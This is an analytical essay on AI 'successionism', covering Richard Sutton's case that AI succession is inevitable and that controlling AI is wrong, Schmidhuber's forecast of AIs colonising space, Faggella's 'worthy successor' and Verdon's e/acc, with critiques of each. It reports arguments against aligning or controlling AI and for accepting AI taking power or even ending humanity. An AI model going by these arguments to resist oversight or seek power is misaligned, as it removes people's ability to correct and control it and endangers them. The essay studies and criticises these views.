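In 2024 Sutton was the second guest in Daniel Faggella's interview series on worthy successors. Faggella, a successionist himself, was a sympathetic host. He took the interview's title, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, from a theme that Sutton has kept repeating. In 2025 Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, so they have less control to lose than they imagine.

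The Turing Award, announced in March 2025, gave Sutton a much larger audience. Shortly afterwards he told BetaKit that AI doomers were "out of line" and that he was disappointed in fellow researchers for helping others to demonise their field. Two months later he gave what Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes as his first large public presentation since the award, again at Upper Bound. There he said that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines that will themselves design new things. The setting was friendly, and Canada's new minister for AI had sent a video greeting about making the country a leader in the technology. BetaKit's reporter contrasted Sutton's optimism with the warnings of Hinton and of Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner.

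Sutton then spoke at the opening of the Inclusion Conference in Shanghai on 11 September 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Government reports that he said fear of AI is "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". Official and local accounts repeated the accusation without naming those he accused or quoting anyone who disagreed. The argument is weak because people who profit from a fear may still be right about the danger, and far more people profit from selling AI than from warning about it.

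Patel's interview, released later that month, contains the fullest statement of Sutton's case. They argued about language models for most of an hour and discussed succession for roughly the last twelve minutes. Patel said he agreed with Sutton's reasons for thinking succession inevitable, but he was less comfortable with it and kept asking how people could steer the change so that it went well for them.

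In the same year, Price published a much less friendly essay in the Journal, accusing the cheerful apocalyptics of believing that "might makes right". Landymore criticized the group even more harshly in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, though he noted that Sutton does not make the decisions at any big technology firm or design its models.

Reports of Sutton's 2026 talks suggest that he spoke mostly about engineering. A third of the abstract for his keynote at a gathering on AI and science at the University of California, Los Angeles, dealt with AI as the next step in the universe's development. In May he lectured at MIT, where Daniela Rus, who directs the university's computer science and AI laboratory, introduced him as a "provocative voice on the big questions in AI". But according to The Tech, he spent the hour on OaK, his design for an agent that sets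 problems for itself and learns from solving them, much as a baby does with a box of toys. He admitted that he could not yet show large-scale examples, because neural networks still forget old lessons when they learn new ones or lose their ability to learn.

Two months later he left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's company, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and reports that he thinks they need a thorough reworking. The founders want an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence.

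At Oak Lab, Sutton is trying to build the kind of machine that he believes will succeed us, which makes it harder to treat him as only a commentator. He says that his goal is to understand intelligence, and the lab's stated aims do not include succession, so he differs from Faggella, who pursues succession as an end.

### What softened and what did not

Since 2023 Sutton has consistently said that AI succession is inevitable, that controlling advanced AIs is a mistake, and that fear is the wrong response. He has even reused his wording, calling for "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in Edmonton and Shanghai in 2025 and again in Los Angeles in 2026.

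Sutton now says more about what people might want from succession. In his 2023 Shanghai talk, he spoke of displacement and told people not to resist. He acknowledged to Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and suggested that people should "seek for things to be voluntary". He said it was "a very important point" that change should not be "imposed on people". He also spoke of succession by AIs or by augmented humans. This was less new, since he had talked of becoming greater beings in 2022 and had said in Toronto that people would inevitably augment themselves.

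Sutton's remark about voluntary change is welcome but slight. He made it near the end of the interview, after Patel had pressed him on giving AIs good values, and he did not say who would have to consent or what should happen if they refused. If most of humanity refused, Sutton would have to choose between voluntary change and succession, and if his argument for inevitability is right, the refusal would make no difference. He can consistently hope that people will consent to something they cannot stop, but their consent would not protect anyone.

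### The four steps

Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable has four steps, which he gave in much the same form in Shanghai and to Patel:

1. People do not agree about how to run the world, and no government or organisation can impose a single point of view on them.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
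4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

The first step seems meant to rule out a halt. If one country banned research on machines smarter than people, others could carry on, and no higher authority could stop them. The second treats intelligence as a scientific problem like any other, which people will solve if enough of them work on it for long enough. The board game Go offers some support for the third. Patel pointed out that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, could beat any human player and that a later program, AlphaZero, would beat AlphaGo every time, so the best humans were nowhere near the highest possible level of play. The fourth step is that greater ability leads to greater power. An investor who hands her money to a better decision-maker will tend to end up richer than one who doesn't, so wealth will move towards the better decision-makers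 without anyone having to seize it.

If all four steps hold, which is disputed, control passes to whatever is most intelligent. Sutton told Patel that the steps lead to succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", so even a sound version of the argument would allow for humans merging with AI instead of being replaced by it. The Xinmin Evening News (2025), covering the Shanghai speech, included augmented humans in the third step but reported that he concluded replacement by AI was unavoidable, which is a stronger claim than the one he made to Patel.

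The versions also differ on timing. In the Shanghai newspaper's account, machines or augmented humans will far surpass today's human intelligence "soon". Sutton told Patel only that researchers would get there "eventually". BetaKit reported in May 2025 that he had previously put the chance of something resembling AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Those odds predate his 2025 speeches and may not reflect his current view. They are quite cautious, leaving an even chance that human-level AI will take until after 2040, but his argument that the outcome is inevitable doesn't depend on any of these dates.

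The steps are only a forecast, and Sutton's reasons for feeling positive about it are separate. He told Patel that he was "just trying to be realistic about where we are" before asking how people should feel about it.

### Dust, stars, life and design

Sutton's first reason is that AI continues people's effort, over thousands of years, to understand their own minds. A working artificial mind would show that they had succeeded, which he regards as a triumph for the humanities as well as for science. This is a reason to be proud of understanding intelligence, but people could understand it without handing anything over to AI.

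He then asks his listeners to step aside from being human and look at things from "the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages in its history. Dust gathered into stars, the stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Now life is giving rise to designed entities, and he thinks we should be proud to bring this about.

The last transition matters so much to Sutton because he distinguishes replication from design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, meaning they copy themselves without needing to know how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how a brain produces thought. An engineer who understands a machine can change any part of it, much faster than evolution changes a species. So far people have designed buildings and tools, none of which could design anything. Once people design something intelligent, it can design further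 machines. Sutton expects that eventually "everything will be done by design and construction" and that replication may stop altogether.

This argument has a gap, because engineers do not understand most of what goes on inside a trained neural network. Training, not the engineer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Sutton has a partial answer. According to The Tech, he hopes for an agent whose core would take about "five pages of code", which anyone could understand. But the code would describe only how the agent learns. The agent's knowledge and desires would depend on its experience, and Sutton insists that its designers should not build them in. Its makers might understand it a little better than parents understand a child, but not in the way an engineer understands a bridge.

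Sutton worries that AI successors could corrupt one another. He told Patel that an AI with spare computing power could send a copy of itself to study Indonesia and then absorb what the copy had learned. Moravec had looked forward to minds that swapped memories freely, but Sutton warned that the returning copy might bring back viruses or hidden goals, and that you could "lose your mind this way". He expects the problem to become a major concern.

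The four stages are less convincing as a reason to welcome succession, because a later stage in a sequence of events need not be better than an earlier one. If the Sun swallowed the Earth, that would be a further stage in the development of the solar system, but it would not be a reason for pride. Landymore makes a related complaint about successionists in general. He writes that they call humanity expendable, yet also give it a vital role in cosmic history as the stepping stone to something greater, and never explain why the cosmos should require this.

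Sutton's more down-to-earth reason is that he thinks the state of the world is "pretty bad". He told Patel that people who are happy with things as they are will distrust change. In his view, humanity may be the best thing there has been, but its record is poor. He also warns against entitlement, as if being here first gave us a right to have everything our way. And he thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified, though he admits he finds it odd that such a strong feeling could be a choice. These points are reasons to be open to change, but they don't favour AI succession over other changes, such as better government by humans.

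### Controlling AIs and controlling people

Sutton believes that the debate about AI repeats an old debate about how to govern people, and that the opponents of control are right in both. He compares open letters calling for a pause in AI research, limits on computing power, and attempts to align AIs with human goals to restrictions on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. According to BetaKit, he told his Edmonton audience that the arguments for the two kinds of control were "eerily similar" and that fear was behind both.

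His alternative, decentralized cooperation, comes from economics. In Shanghai he argued that an economy works best when people have different goals and abilities, because each can then offer something that others want. A baker and a plumber can trade without agreeing about the purpose of life. He sees no reason why AIs with their own goals could not join in on the same terms. According to the Xinmin Evening News, he described cooperation as the source of all the good things in the world and called on people to build institutions for it. He doesn't think it comes easily, and said in Edmonton that humans often "suck" at it. One of the main points his critics dispute is whether cooperation would last between people and far more capable machines.

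Sutton applies the same thinking to individuals. He told Patel that people have real control over their own goals and families but very little over the long-term future, so they should work on what is close to them. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants, because others will want something else and the two sides will fight.

This liberal outlook is coherent, and it explains why Sutton can accept the end of human dominance calmly yet object so strongly to regulation. But the comparison assumes that AIs' freedom matters. Controlling speech is wrong largely because of what it does to speakers. Fitting a car with brakes does not wrong the car, and Sutton's exception for self-driving vehicles in Toronto suggests that he agrees. He therefore needs a way to tell which AIs have a claim to freedom and which are merely dangerous equipment. Until he supplies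 one, a person could share his dislike of tariffs and censorship and still want strict limits on AI.

### Whether extinction would be acceptable

Price asked Sutton for the Wall Street Journal whether he could accept AIs one day deciding that they no longer liked having humans around and wiping them out. In the passage that Slashdot reproduces, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". He said that most species eventually go extinct, and that although humans are the most interesting part of the universe now, he could imagine a time when they no longer were. If humans were really "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he said, "I think it would be OK".

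People who quote only the last few words of Sutton's answer make him sound more callous than he was, because they leave out his condition that humanity actually be an obstacle to the best possible universe. The condition is demanding, since a far more interesting civilisation might exist alongside eight billion people without being held back by them. In that case, his answer would not support killing them. He didn't say that he expected or hoped the condition would hold.

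Price had asked about a decision to kill, but Sutton replied with a general fact about species, most of which die out without anyone intending it. He did not say that the AIs would be doing anything wrong, or who would judge whether humanity was holding the universe back. In the case Price described, the AIs would presumably be the judges. Sutton's answer is also hard to reconcile with what he told Patel that year, because exterminating people would be an extreme way of imposing change on them.

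In the Journal interview, Sutton's underlying view is little changed from 2015, when he asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He thinks that intelligence and understanding are what matter, and that it is ultimately unimportant whether humans are the ones who have them. He stresses that he would like the transition to be voluntary, but this does not mean he would regard the outcome as a disaster if it were not.

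## Jürgen Schmidhuber's view of AI expanding into space without us

Jürgen Schmidhuber shares Sutton's belief that intelligence will outgrow humanity and that nobody need regret it, but he expects most of this to happen far from Earth. He predicts that AIs will leave for space because energy and materials are more plentiful there, while people stay behind on a planet that no longer matters much to history. He also thinks people have a reason to feel safe, based on his technical work on curiosity, because some AIs will find life too interesting to destroy.

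### His work and his quarrels over credit

Schmidhuber is a scientific director of IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, and since 2021 has also run an AI programme at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for Scientific American, he writes that as a boy he decided to build an AI that could learn to become much smarter than he was, so that he could retire and it could colonise the universe. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said such a machine would multiply his "tiny little bit of creativity into infinity".

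Schmidhuber is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network that he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and feed some of their output back in, so that earlier items can affect how they treat later ones. In training, the program compares the network's answer with the right one and passes the error back through the earlier steps, correcting the connections as it goes. Each step back multiplies the error by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.003 per cent of the error is left after 100 steps, too little for the network to learn from items that far back. If it is 1.1, the error grows almost 14,000-fold and swamps everything else. LSTM has memory cells that let the error travel back without shrinking or growing. By 2017 Facebook was using it for 4.5 billion translations a day, though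 other designs have since replaced it in most language systems.

Schmidhuber has argued for years that Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, were credited with ideas that he and others had published first. When Jazzyear asked him about the online controversy, he quoted Elvis Presley as saying that truth is like the sun and nobody can shut it out for long. Asked who deserved to be called the "Father of AI", he said that it takes an entire civilisation to build an AI. These disputes have no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

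### The forecast

Schmidhuber says the price of computing has fallen tenfold every five years since 1941. In 2017 the largest LSTM networks had about a billion connections, and the human cortex has more than 100,000 billion. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes five tenfold steps, or about 25 years, so cheap networks as large as a cortex should arrive in the early 2040s. Another ten steps, or fifty years, would add the raw computing power of ten billion brains. Like Moravec's estimate, this covers only the hardware. For the software, Schmidhuber relies on AIs that set themselves problems and learn by solving them. He expects one as clever as a small animal before long, then one as clever as a monkey, and a human-level AI soon after that.

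Schmidhuber expects AIs to move into space, which is hostile to people but suits properly designed robots. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he told an audience in 2016 that by 2050 there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt. Contrary to the headline, he expected colonizing the galaxy to take a few million years more. Nobody had built such a factory by 2026. Even if the first began work in 2030, the number would have to double every six months to reach a trillion by 2050, since that takes forty doublings.

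By the time of his 2017 essay, Schmidhuber expected AIs to spread through the galaxy in only a few hundred thousand years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so they would have to advance at a large fraction of the speed of light. He suggested they would travel as radio signals from transmitters to receivers, though he granted that putting the receivers in place would take considerable time. The AIs would spread through the rest of the reachable universe over billions of years.

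Schmidhuber expects an enormous variety of AIs rather than a single AI in charge. Their goals would partly conflict, and they would compete and collaborate in niches that change quickly. People who upload their minds could try to join in, but they would have to change "beyond recognition" to keep up, much as Moravec's emigrants would.

In a 2022 German-language interview, SRF's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Schmidhuber says that most AIs will go where most of the physical resources are, to build more and bigger AIs, and that those that don't will play no large role. This is the best part of his forecast, because it needs only a few AIs that spread and copy themselves. After enough time, they would make up most of the AIs in existence, whatever the others preferred. This holds only if no human or machine stops the first few from copying themselves.

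### How much sunlight the Earth gets

Schmidhuber often says that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. This is easy to check. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so at the Earth's distance *d* it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share it intercepts is the second area divided by the first:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

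The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is 149.6 million kilometres, so *R*/2*d* is about 0.0000213. The square of this number is the fraction of sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Schmidhuber is therefore right, with a factor of two to spare.

The Earth's tiny share of the Sun's output is about 170,000 terawatts, more than 8,000 times what humanity uses. AIs would have plenty of energy here before they needed to look further, and if they set out to capture the rest of the Sun's output, they would have to leave a gap deliberately for daylight to keep reaching us. The case for going into space is also weaker for materials than for energy. The asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber places the first factories, has less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass, although lifting material off an asteroid takes much less effort than lifting it off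 a planet. So the calculation gives AIs a good reason to expand into space, but no reason to leave the Earth alone.

### Curiosity as compression progress

Schmidhuber's reason for thinking that some AIs would leave it alone rests on an exact definition of curiosity. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), he describes an agent that stores everything it has observed and keeps trying to describe this history more briefly. Compressing data means finding a regularity in it. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, takes only a few symbols to write down, and someone who knows it can record the paths of many falling apples in far fewer bits than someone who doesn't.

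The agent earns a reward whenever it gets better at this. Let *h* be its history so far, and let C(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits that it needs to record *h* using the compression program *p*. When the agent improves its program from *p*-old to *p*-new, the reward is

*r* = C(*p*-old, *h*) − C(*p*-new, *h*)

which is the number of bits saved. Both programs have to work on the same history, because otherwise the agent could earn a reward just by switching to easier data.

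Suppose the agent watches a lamp flash red or green 1,000 times. At first it finds no pattern, so it needs 1,000 bits to store the sequence, one for each flash. Then it finds that the same ten flashes keep repeating. It can now store the sequence in about 50 bits, 10 for the block and perhaps 40 for the instruction to repeat it, and it gets a reward of 950 for the bits saved. If it keeps watching, it saves no more bits and gets no more reward. It would also get no reward from a lamp that flashed at random, because storing that sequence would always take 1,000 bits, or from a lamp that was always off, because it could describe that in a few bits from the start. The agent therefore stops watching what is familiar or random and looks for things it doesn't yet understand but can learn.

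An earlier version from 1990 rewarded the agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that it would learn most where it was most often wrong. Such an agent would watch random noise forever, because noise would always surprise it. Schmidhuber saw this flaw within a year and rewarded improvements in prediction instead.

He separates beauty from interest in the same way. An observer finds one of two comparable things more beautiful if they can describe it in fewer bits, and finds a thing interesting while the number of bits they need is still falling. He applies this to music, jokes and science, and to the grin he noticed in the mirror while learning to juggle. In 2008 the theory had little direct support as psychology. He was still proposing experiments to test it, though one related measure had predicted some patterns in where people look. But programmers can build agents that work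 this way whether or not people do, and his laboratory had been building simple ones since 1990.

### Would a curious AI protect life?

According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Schmidhuber has argued in papers and interviews that AIs will, unless something goes wrong, find humanity fascinating and want to protect it. To draw this conclusion from AIs' curiosity, he must also assume that living things, and the civilisation that produced AI, contain far more undiscovered regularities than bare rock does. He must assume too that an AI that destroyed them would lose the rewards it could have earned by studying them.

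By his own formula, however, an AI would lose this motive once it had learned everything it could about life. It would save no more bits by watching life, and would be as bored as the agent with the lamp. Schmidhuber accepts this. In the 2017 essay he expects some AIs to stay interested in life at least until they fully understand it, but he does not estimate how long that would take. People might hold an AI's attention for longer by continuing to invent things, but a cleverer AI would work out those inventions sooner.

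Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, raise a more damaging objection on their website, If Anyone Builds It. An AI that wanted only simple explanations could get them much faster without us. It could build devices that turn a short "seed" number into a long stream of data that looks random, and then reveal the seed. If a 200-bit seed produces a million bits, the AI has to store the whole million until it learns the seed. It then needs only the seed and a short program, so it earns a reward of nearly a million, and it can repeat this with the next device. An AI with that goal would have no reason to find this pointless, as humans would. Yudkowsky put the objection to Schmidhuber in person after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

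Schmidhuber's own paper includes a good example of such data, the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical test though a very short program computes all of them. The formula rewards any saving of bits, so it rewards the thousandth seed too. A defender could reply that the thousandth seed is no longer a new kind of regularity and shouldn't count as a discovery, which fits what most people mean by curiosity. But the defender would then have to write a better formula, which brings back the problem of the robot and the vase.

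The argument has gaps even without the seeds. An AI could be curious about people without caring how they fare, just as biologists find mice fascinating but laboratory mice benefit little from it. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber openly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat", meaning that it may harm the curious agent, but the worry for people would be harm to whatever the agent was curious about. An AI might also decide that it needed only a few thousand people, or good records of how people used to live.

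Many AIs would not be curious in this sense. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* against assuming that any sufficiently clever machine would share human emotions and desires. Schmidhuber can answer that he deliberately builds curiosity in. But other people will build other machines, and he himself predicts that AIs will have all kinds of conflicting goals, so the curious ones would have to be strong enough to protect life from the rest.

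He has sometimes given a nearly opposite reason for calm. In 2017 he told BCG, in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that frogs are mostly interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians, and that superintelligent AIs will likewise be interested mostly in one another. He also said that people don't kill ants just for being less clever. Yet The Hindu headlined an interview with him that same year *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. The two views are compatible if a few AIs study life while most ignore it, which is roughly what he says in the essay. But then people's safety depends mainly on the AIs that ignore them, and it is an open question whether indifference would protect anyone.

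### History converging on 2040

Schmidhuber has also tried to date the end of human-dominated history. In a 2006 paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he observed that the intervals between great breakthroughs in computing had roughly halved each time. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer some two centuries later. The theory of computation and the first working computers followed about a century after that, and the World Wide Web half a century later, in 1990. By this pattern, the next interval should be 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. The sum of these intervals never exceeds 50 years, so an endless series of revolutions would have to fit in before 2040, a date he called Omega.

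He then found the same halving throughout human history, measured back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes. These are some of the steps.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | What Schmidhuber places there |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans start to spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 4 | 1720 | Steam engines and the start of the industrial revolution |
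| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers and spacecraft |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers and the web |

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because he allows an error of a little over 10 per cent on each date, which comes to more than 4,000 years for the first. Some of the steps also combine many developments. The one for about 1400 includes the largest empire in history, guns, the voyages of Chinese and European fleets, the Renaissance and the Reformation. Almost any century would qualify under criteria that broad.

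Schmidhuber himself raised better objections than these. He wrote that he was born in 1963 and wanted to see Omega, so he had a motive to notice patterns that put it within his lifetime. He imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at European printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. By the same reasoning, this historian would have expected history to converge in about 1540. He also suspected that such lists reflect the way people remember. If people's memories and history books give as much space to the last century as to the two before it, and as much again to the four before those, then important events will seem to be speeding up whatever the date.

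That last explanation is probably right, and it would account for the pattern without any convergence. It is easy to find a suitable event afterwards. The 1525 historian would have found one, and someone could now argue that the arrival of large language models was the next step, due in about 2020. The rest of Schmidhuber's forecast depends on the falling price of computing and the resources in space, not on Omega.

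### Does he endorse succession?

People most often quote Schmidhuber as saying that humans won't play a significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, "But that's OK". He usually welcomes this outcome, although that quote alone could express mere acceptance. In a longer version of his 2016 remarks, in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2016*, he says people should be proud to belong to a process comparable to the invention of life. At a United Nations summit in 2017, he said that we can "still feel beauty" in being part of it, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He told SRF that humanity is a stirrup-holder, someone who helps a rider into the saddle, for something greater. By his own account, he has also worked towards this outcome since his youth, so he wants to bring succession about as well as accepting it.

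Schmidhuber welcomes the loss of humanity's leading role, which he expects people to survive. He told SRF that nobody wants to replace us and that there are still many more ants than humans. When the Journal asked Sutton whether he could accept extermination, Sutton gave a condition under which he could. Schmidhuber usually answers that the question won't arise. His position is milder if one believes his forecast, but it leaves open what he would say if the forecast were wrong.

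Schmidhuber's reasons for approving are weak. He told SRF that the end of human-dominated history isn't bad, because it is the natural course of the world, and that the universe has been growing more complex for billions of years. But diseases are natural too, and complexity can grow in ways nobody would want. At the UN summit he spoke of what the universe "wants", but the universe has no wishes for people to follow.

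In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from the early 2010s, Schmidhuber was asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly. He replied that physics and the available resources will determine which goals help AIs to multiply. On which values are good, he wrote, "The survivors will define this in hindsight". He may have meant only that the winners will promote their own values, which they probably will. If he meant that whatever survives is good, then Price's charge that the cheerful apocalyptics think "might makes right" fits him better than it fits Sutton. His reassurance would also mean nothing, since any outcome would count as OK.

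### Where he and Sutton differ

Schmidhuber and Sutton both compare the coming change to the origin of life, which is one of Sutton's four stages, and both tell people not to be afraid. Sutton rates humanity more highly. He calls people the most interesting part of the universe at present, while Schmidhuber advises people to stop thinking of humans as the crown of creation.

Sutton and Schmidhuber also object to controlling AI for different reasons. Sutton thinks it is wrong because it resembles controlling people, whereas Schmidhuber thinks it is futile. Once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, he wrote in the email interview, many users will give it many different goals, so attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". One reader was shocked that he had not drawn the obvious conclusion that whoever finds such a recipe shouldn't publish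 it. Another noticed a tension between the varied ecology he predicts and his view that, within the next few decades, a human-level AI could quite likely make itself massively superhuman in hours or days. An AI that quick might take over before it had any competitors, which would prevent that ecology from forming.

Schmidhuber is more hopeful about concentrated power in *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, as quoted by a user of the Mojeek forum. He says a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten, so a few big companies won't control AI and everyone will own a cheap and powerful one. His figures follow from the usual tenfold fall in price every five years. But prices fall for rich buyers too, and a company that can spend a thousand times as much as its customers will still have about a thousand times the computing power.

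Schmidhuber is more concrete than Sutton about near-term dangers. When the email interviewer asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe people out, he answered, "Low for the next few months." He told SRF that a cheap drone could already learn to recognise someone's face, follow them, and drop rat poison into their tea at a picnic. He thought nuclear weapons were far worse, because a single bomb had been able to destroy a city without any AI for sixty years. According to Teslarati, he admits that some AI research goes into weapons but says about 95 per cent of it is aimed at making human lives longer, healthier and happier. These remarks are weak evidence about superintelligence, which could become more dangerous than the hydrogen bomb even if today's AI is less so.

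He covered much of the same ground in an interview with Tim Scarfe for the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025) dates the interview to January 2025, and the show notes on VoiceRank appear to outline the same one. He discussed what people would do in a world dominated by AIs, using the term *Homo ludens*, the human who plays. He also argued that commercial pressure favours friendly AIs, presumably because customers won't pay for unfriendly ones. That is a fair point about products, but it has little force for the AIs in his forecast, which choose their own goals and have no customers.

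## Researchers who accept succession on conditions

Sutton and Schmidhuber expect the most capable AIs to take over, and neither requires those AIs to meet a standard first. Daniel Faggella would hand control only to an AI that met one, and he worries that the current race between companies will produce an AI that doesn't. A few researchers and engineers have expressed related views, but their standards differ so much that an AI could easily meet one and fail the others.

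### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella is an organiser and writer, not a scientist. He hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about who should steer the future after humanity. He argues that creating a worthy successor is the proper purpose of AGI.

He requires two traits in a successor. The first is consciousness, because he thinks a universe without experience would contain nothing of value. At his New York symposium, he described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing there is, and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. He asked whether we shouldn't let an AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine.

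The second trait is an expanding range of powers. Faggella's essay "Potentia and Potestas" takes the first word of its title from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who used the Latin *potentia* for a thing's power to act and to go on existing. A bacterium can swim towards sugar, a crow can make a tool, and a person can build a machine and write a symphony. Faggella wants the range of powers to keep growing. He believes that most of what is valuable has yet to be discovered, and that only minds with new powers will discover it.

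Consciousness and growth each cover a weakness in the other. An AI that grew without being conscious could fill the galaxy with machinery that experiences nothing, and a conscious AI that never grew might enjoy itself only until a disaster destroyed it. But neither trait concerns how the AI treats people. A ruthless AI could have both, as humans did while they drove other species to extinction. Faggella knows this, and his torch metaphor implies that people may stop carrying it.

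Some guests on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, set more conditions for succession than he does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of AI widely known, was the first guest in its series on worthy successors, in July 2024. The podcast titled his episode "AGI That Saves Room for Us", a condition that is not one of Faggella's two. The series was meant to end after six episodes but had reached thirty by May 2026. Its guests include sceptics such as the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who calls AI a "deep fake of intelligence", so appearing on it does not imply agreement with Faggella.

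Faggella wants developers to slow down until they know how to build a worthy AI, since an unworthy one might put the flame out for good. This sets him apart from most people who look forward to succession. He runs a second series on how governments might control AGI, in which Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argued for new global coordination. A longtermist who cared only about the far future could easily defend slowing down, because a century spent getting the successor right is negligible if it will last for billions of years.

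### The symposia in San Francisco and New York

Faggella held the first of his two best-known gatherings in June 2025, at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, quotes a LinkedIn post in which Faggella claimed that the guests included founders of companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". The second claim is hard to believe. Faggella also wrote that the big laboratories know AGI "is likely to end humanity" but don't talk about it.

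A Wired reporter at the event counted about a hundred guests and described three talks. Ginevra Davis, who wrote *The Silicon Man*, doubted that anyone could translate human values into a machine. She proposed "cosmic alignment" instead, which means building AI that looks for deeper values people have not found yet. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned against building AI before anyone understands consciousness, since people might enslave an AI that can suffer or trust one that can't. Faggella, who spoke last, told Wired that his event was not a campaign to destroy humanity and that, if anything, it argued for slower progress.

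Johnson's warning is a problem for Davis's proposal. If nobody understands consciousness, nobody can tell whether an AI that claims to have found a deeper value has done so or has malfunctioned. People would have to judge the claim by the values they already hold, or take the AI's word for it.

The second symposium took place that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, by invitation only. Vox's reporter could name only the keynote speakers, but she reported that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that shape the American government's AI policy. Their presence is poor evidence of how many researchers agree, since people also go to such events out of curiosity. Faggella told the audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. The audience applauded loudly when he said they could tie their moral hopes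 forever "to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

One keynote speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, disagreed. Carson, who now campaigns for AI safeguards, said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called him brave for entering "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. Faggella may well have been right, and he deserves credit for inviting Carson. But he also conceded that few people outside the room would hand the future over, even to a worthy successor, and none of his criteria gives the public a say in that decision.

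### Guillaume Verdon and the direction of physics

Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), runs a company that aims to build extremely efficient computers. He has called e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's tendency to produce more intelligent systems. He has also written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence can run on flesh or silicon as far as the movement is concerned. His attitude is the most active of the five because he wants people to speed the process up, and he requires only that a successor continue the growth.

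He and a co-author set out the reasoning in 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a result in thermodynamics associated with the physicist Gavin Crooks. Suppose that a small system changes in some way and gives off heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T*. The change and its exact reverse are not equally likely:

P(change) / P(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

Boltzmann's constant, *k*, converts temperature, *T*, into energy. A change that gives off 10*kT*, a minute amount of heat, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, so changes that release a lot of heat are very hard to undo. The physicist Jeremy England used this result to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy may tend to organise itself in ways that absorb and release more of it, which could help explain life. Verdon extends the idea to civilisations and AI, arguing that the universe favours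 whatever captures the most energy and that people should therefore help this process along.

The formula is sound, but it compares a change only with its own reverse, so it gives no reason to expect intelligent machines over anything else that gives off heat. A forest fire, for example, is irreversible and releases in an afternoon the energy that trees took decades to store, yet it leaves less organisation than there was before. England's suggestion is still a hypothesis about simple matter, far from a law of history. Even if physics did give the universe a direction, that would be no better a reason to approve of succession than Sutton's four stages. People are also part of the universe, so their wish to survive would be as much a part of that direction as any machine.

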